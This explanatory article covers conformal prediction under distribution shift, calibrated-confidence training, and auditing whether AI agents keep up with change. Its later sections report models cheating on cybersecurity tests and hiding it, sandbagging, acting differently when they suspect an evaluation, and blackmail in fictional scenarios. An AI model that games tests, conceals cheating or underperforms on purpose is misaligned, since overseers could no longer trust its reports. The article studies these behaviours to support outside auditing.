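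Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped this assumption by adjusting the margin after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the company will accept, here 0.1. Its current error setting, $\alpha_t$, determines the margin, which is wide enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors. After each delivery, the company updates the setting:

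$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the arrival fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\gamma = 0.05$, each miss lowers the setting by 0.045, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.005, which narrows it slightly.

The table shows what happens if the bridge closure makes every forecast wrong by 19 minutes and the company keeps using its old record of errors.

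| Delivery after the closure | Error setting ($\alpha_t$) | Margin in minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 18.0 | miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 18.9 | miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 19.8 | hit |
| 4 | 0.015 | 19.7 | hit |
| 11 | 0.050 | 19.0 | hit |
| 12 | 0.055 | 18.9 | miss |
| 13 | 0.010 | 19.8 | hit |

Deliveries 5 to 10 are also hits. From the third delivery onwards, the company has nine hits for every miss, which is its target.

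Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run share of misses approaches $\alpha$ however the world changes. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

The setting can't fall far below 0, because the method then reports an unlimited range, which never misses. It can't rise far above 1 either, because the range is then empty and always misses. Since the setting always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, misses can't exceed the target for long. The share of misses over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

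$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma\, T}.$$

Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$ in their experiments. With that value and a target of 10%, the share of misses could still be as high as 28% after 1,000 steps, but after 10,000 steps it must be within two percentage points of the target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data.

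The guarantee therefore gives little protection just after a jump. If the closure made every forecast 30 minutes wrong, no margin based on the old errors would be wide enough. The company would miss three deliveries in a row before the setting fell below 0 with $\gamma = 0.05$, and 23 with $\gamma = 0.005$. It would then settle into reporting nine unlimited ranges for every miss, which meets the target but is useless to customers. To give useful ranges again, the company has to add the new errors to its record or improve its forecasts.

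A larger step size shortens the run of misses but makes the margin fluctuate more by chance, much as large steps make an adaptive filter follow noise. In a simplified model, Gibbs and Candès find that the best step size grows with the square root of the speed at which the correct setting moves, so if the setting moves four times as fast, the step should be twice as large. The method works without an estimate of the speed of change, but choosing a good step size requires one.

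Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility with a coverage target of 90%. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version with a fixed setting fell below the target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed close to it. But Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so even 23 misses in a row would have lowered it by only about four percentage points. The adaptive version also did much worse when they measured errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the predicted volatility. A system can adapt more easily if it measures its errors on a scale that stays meaningful when conditions change.

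The method also needs the outcome of every forecast before it makes the next one. That is realistic for daily share prices but not for many decisions AI agents make, such as blocking a suspicious payment.

### From ranges to decisions

Conformal risk control applies the same idea to decisions. It adjusts a setting that makes the system more or less cautious, rather than a range, and limits the average loss. Suppose a bank's agent approves payments up to some amount and sends larger ones to a human. The bank has records of 99 past payments and will accept a 5% risk of approving a fraudulent one. The method picks the highest limit at which the agent would have approved at most four frauds among the 99. The maximum is four because the method counts the next payment as a possible fifth, which would make five in 100, or 5%.

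This guarantee also assumes that the next payment resembles the past ones, and the agent's own decisions can break that assumption. Fraudsters who discover the limit will send payments just below it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that most conformal methods for decisions assume that a system's choices after deployment don't affect the data it receives. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) addresses the harder case of a system that keeps learning while its actions change the data.

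One established way to handle such shifts is to give more weight to past cases that resemble current ones. If night-time payments rise from 10% to 30% of the total, each past night-time payment counts three times as much. Gibbs and Candès point out that this works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. It wouldn't help, for example, if night-time payments became a sign of fraud.

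### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers often train language models on questions with known answers, rewarding a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, this encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, since a wrong guess loses nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes the reward so that the model also has to state its confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. From the usual reward it subtracts a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result $c$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

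$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

If a model's true chance of being right is $p$, its average reward is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that maximum is $p^2$. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model can also increase its reward by finding better answers.

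On a variety of datasets, this training made models much better calibrated while keeping their accuracy high. The improvement carried over to kinds of questions outside the training data. Other researchers have used related rewards. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned calibration through a betting game devised by Stangel and colleagues, in which a confident answer wins a lot if it is right and loses a lot if it is wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while still reasoning.

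A model can do well on new kinds of questions and still do poorly after the world changes. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the facts of some kind and reports 90% confidence in each. If 20% of those facts then change, it is right about only 72%, but nothing in the questions shows this. To stay calibrated, it has to multiply its original confidence by the chance that the fact still holds ($0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$). It could learn this from dated questions if the training data include both an old answer and a later one.

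A model with calibrated confidence can also decide when to abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and abstaining earns nothing, the model should answer only when its confidence is above $k/(1+k)$, which is 50% for $k = 1$ and 90% for $k = 9$. The same confidence estimate can therefore be used for many values of $k$, whereas a model trained to abstain at one fixed threshold would need retraining for another.

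In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, including some that depend on outdated information. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. One would expect this if that training rewarded right answers and didn't penalize guessing.

### A possible training design

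A developer could train all three estimates together in simulated episodes with hidden changes. This proposed design is untested as a whole, although researchers have tried some of its parts.

In each episode, an agent places orders for a simulated warehouse. A hidden rule determines which supplier is best, and the rule changes every 10, 50 or 200 steps on average, or never. The developer varies the noise and the harm from a bad order independently of how fast the rule changes. Otherwise, the agent might learn that fast change always means high stakes, and become cautious because of the speed alone. Some episodes include predictable changes and changes that don't affect the best choice, so the agent learns not to react to them.

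At random moments, the agent estimates the chance that it will complete its next task correctly without help. Shortly after a change, it also forecasts how many steps it will need to regain its earlier success rate. The developer scores both forecasts against what happens.

If the agent were scored only on its forecasts, it could get a perfect Brier score by forecasting certain failure and then failing on purpose. The combined reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* prevents this for the forecast about the next task, because deliberate failure earns 0 while an honest attempt earns $p^2$ on average, where $p$ is the chance of success. The forecast of recovery time needs a similar safeguard, such as a reward for recovering quickly.

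The agent then chooses between acting and using a fallback, such as asking a human. The simulator copies the episode at that point and runs both choices, so the developer can see what harm the fallback prevents and what benefit it loses. The developer can't make this comparison in real use, where only one of the two happens.

The penalty for needless caution has to match the benefit lost. If a good order earns £1, a bad one loses £9 and the fallback earns nothing, the agent should again act only above 90% confidence. These payoffs already penalise needless caution, because the agent misses out on £1 whenever it falls back and a good order was possible. If the developer subtracted another £1 in those cases, the agent would start acting at 82%, which is too bold. If the fallback does harm, as when a car blocks a junction, the developer should subtract that harm from the fallback's payoff.

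Training should leave out some speeds and kinds of change so that they can be used for testing. An agent trained only in changing worlds may treat every surprise as a change, as some people did in the experiments on noise and volatility. Singh and colleagues found that practice on changed tasks helped a small model with new ones, which gives some reason to expect that recovery can be trained. But their agents made no forecasts and had no option to decline.

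### Developers' written guidance

Anthropic and OpenAI also describe in public documents how their models should behave when information is limited. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude often can't verify who it is talking to or see the wider situation, so it may need to be unusually careful about high-stakes actions. As in the risk view, the reasons for caution are missing information and high stakes.

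OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". An earlier OpenAI post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), explains that a model "can only rely on what's observable in the current interaction". It also describes guidance that favours reversible actions but balances this against finishing the task quickly and effectively.

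According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the revised Spec says models should weigh the usefulness of stored context against risks such as its being out of date. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically asks the user before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. This particular change could mean fraud, so the agent has reason to ask even if suppliers rarely change their details. Asking also does little harm here, since most bills can wait a day.

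None of this guidance makes caution depend on how fast the world is changing compared with how fast the model can adapt. Written guidance also doesn't ensure the behaviour it describes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. According to OpenAI's earlier post, one reason is that a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

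### Whether trained caution carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested older Claude models in fictional situations where a model could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. First they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model behaved well. This lowered its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

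A quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, worked just as well with far less text. The model trained on it also did better on a broader test of behaviour than the models trained on situations like the original test. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

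These results suggest that training a model to be cautious in a changing world should include reasons as well as examples. A model could learn to explain that it is checking a price because the price is a month old and a mistake would be expensive. A model that only copies the act of checking might check everything, or only prices.

However, Kutasov and colleagues tested whether models behaved ethically, not whether they could make accurate estimates. A model might understand why old information calls for care and still wrongly believe that its own information is recent. A developer could measure how much explanations help by training one model on the warehouse episodes alone and another on the same episodes with explanations, then comparing their forecasts and choices under kinds of change that neither had met.

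## Checking a system's self-assessment from outside

The developer that trains a system to judge whether it is keeping up with change has an interest in the result, so customers and regulators need a way to check the system's judgment. An auditor could test the system in a simulated warehouse like the one in the training design, with changes that neither the system nor its developer has seen.

### Planting changes and timing the recovery

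The auditor first decides the size and timing of each change and keeps this schedule secret. A small change might make one supplier worse, while a large one might reverse the ranking of all the suppliers. Singh and colleagues' AGNI shows how to plant such changes for agents that work in a computer terminal.

At fixed intervals, the agent reports whether it is keeping up and how many more orders it needs to get back to its normal success rate. The auditor stores each answer before the results come in, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. The intervals have to be fixed because asking only after a change would reveal the change to the agent. An agent that hasn't noticed a change will forecast that it needs no more orders to recover.

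The auditor then times the actual recovery, keeping the simulated market unchanged until the recovery is complete. Suppose the real market changes every 50 orders, and the audit gives these results.

| Size of change | Forecast recovery, in orders | Actual recovery, in orders | Adaptation ratio from the forecast | Actual adaptation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Medium | 15 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
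| Large | 30 | 90 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The agent always keeps up according to its own forecasts, but it actually falls behind after large changes. An average would not show this. If 80% of real changes are small, 15% medium and 5% large, the average recovery takes about 12 orders, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

The auditor also has to count both missed alarms and false alarms, since an agent that always reports trouble never misses any. Suppose the auditor plants 200 changes and the agent fails to recover in time from 40 of them. If it raises the alarm for 30 of those, it misses a quarter of its failures. If it also raises the alarm for 20 of the 160 changes it handles well, its false alarm rate is 12.5%.

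The same rates can produce mostly false alarms in real use, where changes that outpace the agent are rarer. If only 2% of changes outpace it, 1,000 changes produce 15 correct alarms and about 123 false ones. If each alarm makes the agent refer 30 orders to a human at £2 each, a correct alarm must prevent more than about £550 of losses on average for the alarms to be worthwhile.

### What sixty clean tests show

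An agent that passes every test may still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails after a share $p$ of changes, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Sixty clean tests show only that the failure rate is below about 5%. One failure among the sixty raises that bound to about 8%. The auditor needs about 3,000 clean tests to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 changes.

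The tests also have to be independent. If the sixty tests consist of six changes repeated ten times each, and the agent handles a given change the same way every time, the auditor has only six independent results. The upper bound is then 39%.

Rare, large changes are the hardest to audit. If one real change in twenty is large, a random sample of sixty contains about three large ones. Even if the system passes all three, its failure rate on large changes could be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). The auditor should therefore introduce large changes much more often than they naturally occur and report those results separately. Outside a simulator, this is slow. If each recovery takes ten days, 300 tests run one after another in a real warehouse would take more than eight years. Auditors can also introduce only changes that somebody has thought of, and a blackout across a third of San Francisco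 might not have been among them.

### Who gains from a wrong ratio

A developer that sells unattended work profits if customers believe its system adapts quickly. One that fears lawsuits may prefer to understate the system's speed, so that a human approves more decisions and takes the blame for them. Badly balanced training rewards can also lead a system to overstate or understate how quickly it adapts. A developer can even mislead with accurate numbers, by testing only the kinds of change its system handles well.

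Models' accounts of their own behaviour are not reliable enough to accept without an outside check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. An auditor who counts missed alarms also needs known cases to estimate how many the count leaves out.

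There is less evidence that models understate their abilities without being prompted to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises an AISI report from December 2025, which found that models could deliberately underperform when prompted, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models nevertheless requires evaluators to minimise this risk and add safety margins. A safety margin for adaptation might be to let a system act alone only if its measured recovery time is less than half the usual interval between changes.

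A system that computes its own ratio of recovery time to time between changes can get both numbers wrong. Suppose the market changes every 50 orders and the agent detects only half of the changes. It recovers in 30 orders from the changes it detects and in 90 from those it misses, so its average recovery takes 60 orders and its true ratio is 1.2. But the agent counts only the changes it detects, so it calculates that the market changes every 100 orders and that it recovers in 30, and it reports a ratio of 0.3.

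An auditor who counts the real changes from suppliers' price lists would replace the 100 with 50 and get 0.6. That is still too low, but the mismatch shows that the agent misses half of the changes. If the auditor also times the recoveries, the result is the correct 1.2. So the auditor needs an independent estimate of either the rate of change or the recovery time to discover the error, and of both to correct it. The rate of change is usually easier to estimate, because an auditor can measure it without access to the system.

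Independent checks are also getting harder to arrange. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI models have helped debug the software that tests them. AGNI uses GPT-5.5 to choose its changes, so an audit of GPT-5.5 would need another source. Outside testers depend on the developer for access, too. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

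### When the system suspects a test

An audit predicts a system's real behaviour only if the system behaves the same way when audited as it does in use. UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

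A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. But if the thought does change what the model does, only about two of the sixty clean runs resemble ordinary work, and two clean runs leave an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because nearly all of them would again show how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

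*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the published results don't include the size or direction of the effect of this awareness.

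It is not obvious whether a system will behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured shifted its results substantially, and a correct description shifted them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

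In a small experiment, a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, behaved much better when told it was being tested, which is the effect auditors usually fear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding a line saying the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment that the model could easily recognise as artificial.

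The main danger in auditing how an agent adapts is that the agent guesses what the auditor is measuring. A planted change is itself a clue, and an agent that expects one may recheck assumptions it would normally take for granted, and so recover faster than it would in ordinary use. It might also mistake a real obstacle for part of the test and ignore it. The auditor can make the test harder to guess by including runs without any change and asking for routine forecasts that the agent also makes outside the audit. The auditor can also measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined for four models. The best check is to compare recovery times in the audit with those after real changes, such as a database migration that was going to happen anyway.

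### Rules for systems whose world drifts

Regulators already have to deal with AI systems that go out of date. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan when it reviews the device, and the maker can then carry out the planned updates without a new submission for each.

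This arrangement can make adaptation much faster. Suppose a hospital's mix of patients changes every eight weeks, retraining a model takes four weeks, and a new review adds twelve. Without a plan, the ratio of update time to the time between changes is 2. With a plan, it is 0.5. If an update fails the plan's tests, the maker should not release it, and an update outside the plan may need a fresh review. But the plan covers changes to the device, and the maker has to foresee which ones the device will need. A 2019 plan for a sepsis model might have allowed yearly retraining and still been of little use when COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020.

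*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they go on sale. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal problems that don't appear in any single system's record. The purpose, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The provider must therefore act first, and must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 72 sets no numerical limit on how far performance may fall.

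The AI Act's high-risk rules have been delayed. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

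The monitoring duty formally began on 2 August 2026 for providers of some regulated products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. These providers must therefore monitor compliance with requirements that will not apply for another two years.

Many companies also monitor data drift, whether or not a law requires it. They compare recent inputs with the training data and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. A common measure from credit scoring, the population stability index, divides the inputs into groups. If a group's share was $e_i$ in the training data and is $a_i$ now, the index is

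$$\sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

When night-time payments rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the index is 0.27. By convention, a value above 0.25 is a large shift. An engineer then looks into the cause, and the bank decides what to do, which may mean retraining the model or bringing back an older version. If night-time payments become a sign of fraud while their share stays at 10%, the index stays at zero and no alarm goes off. The bank can catch this change by also tracking the model's errors, but it may not learn for weeks which payments were fraudulent.

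None of these practices requires anyone to measure how long a system takes to recover from a change and compare that with how soon the next one is likely. They also do not test the system's own forecasts or count the work lost to needless caution. Providers could collect much of this information by recording three dates for every real change: when it began, when someone or the system noticed it, and when performance returned to normal. If the system also logged its forecasts, an auditor could check them against these dates without running a test that the system might recognise.
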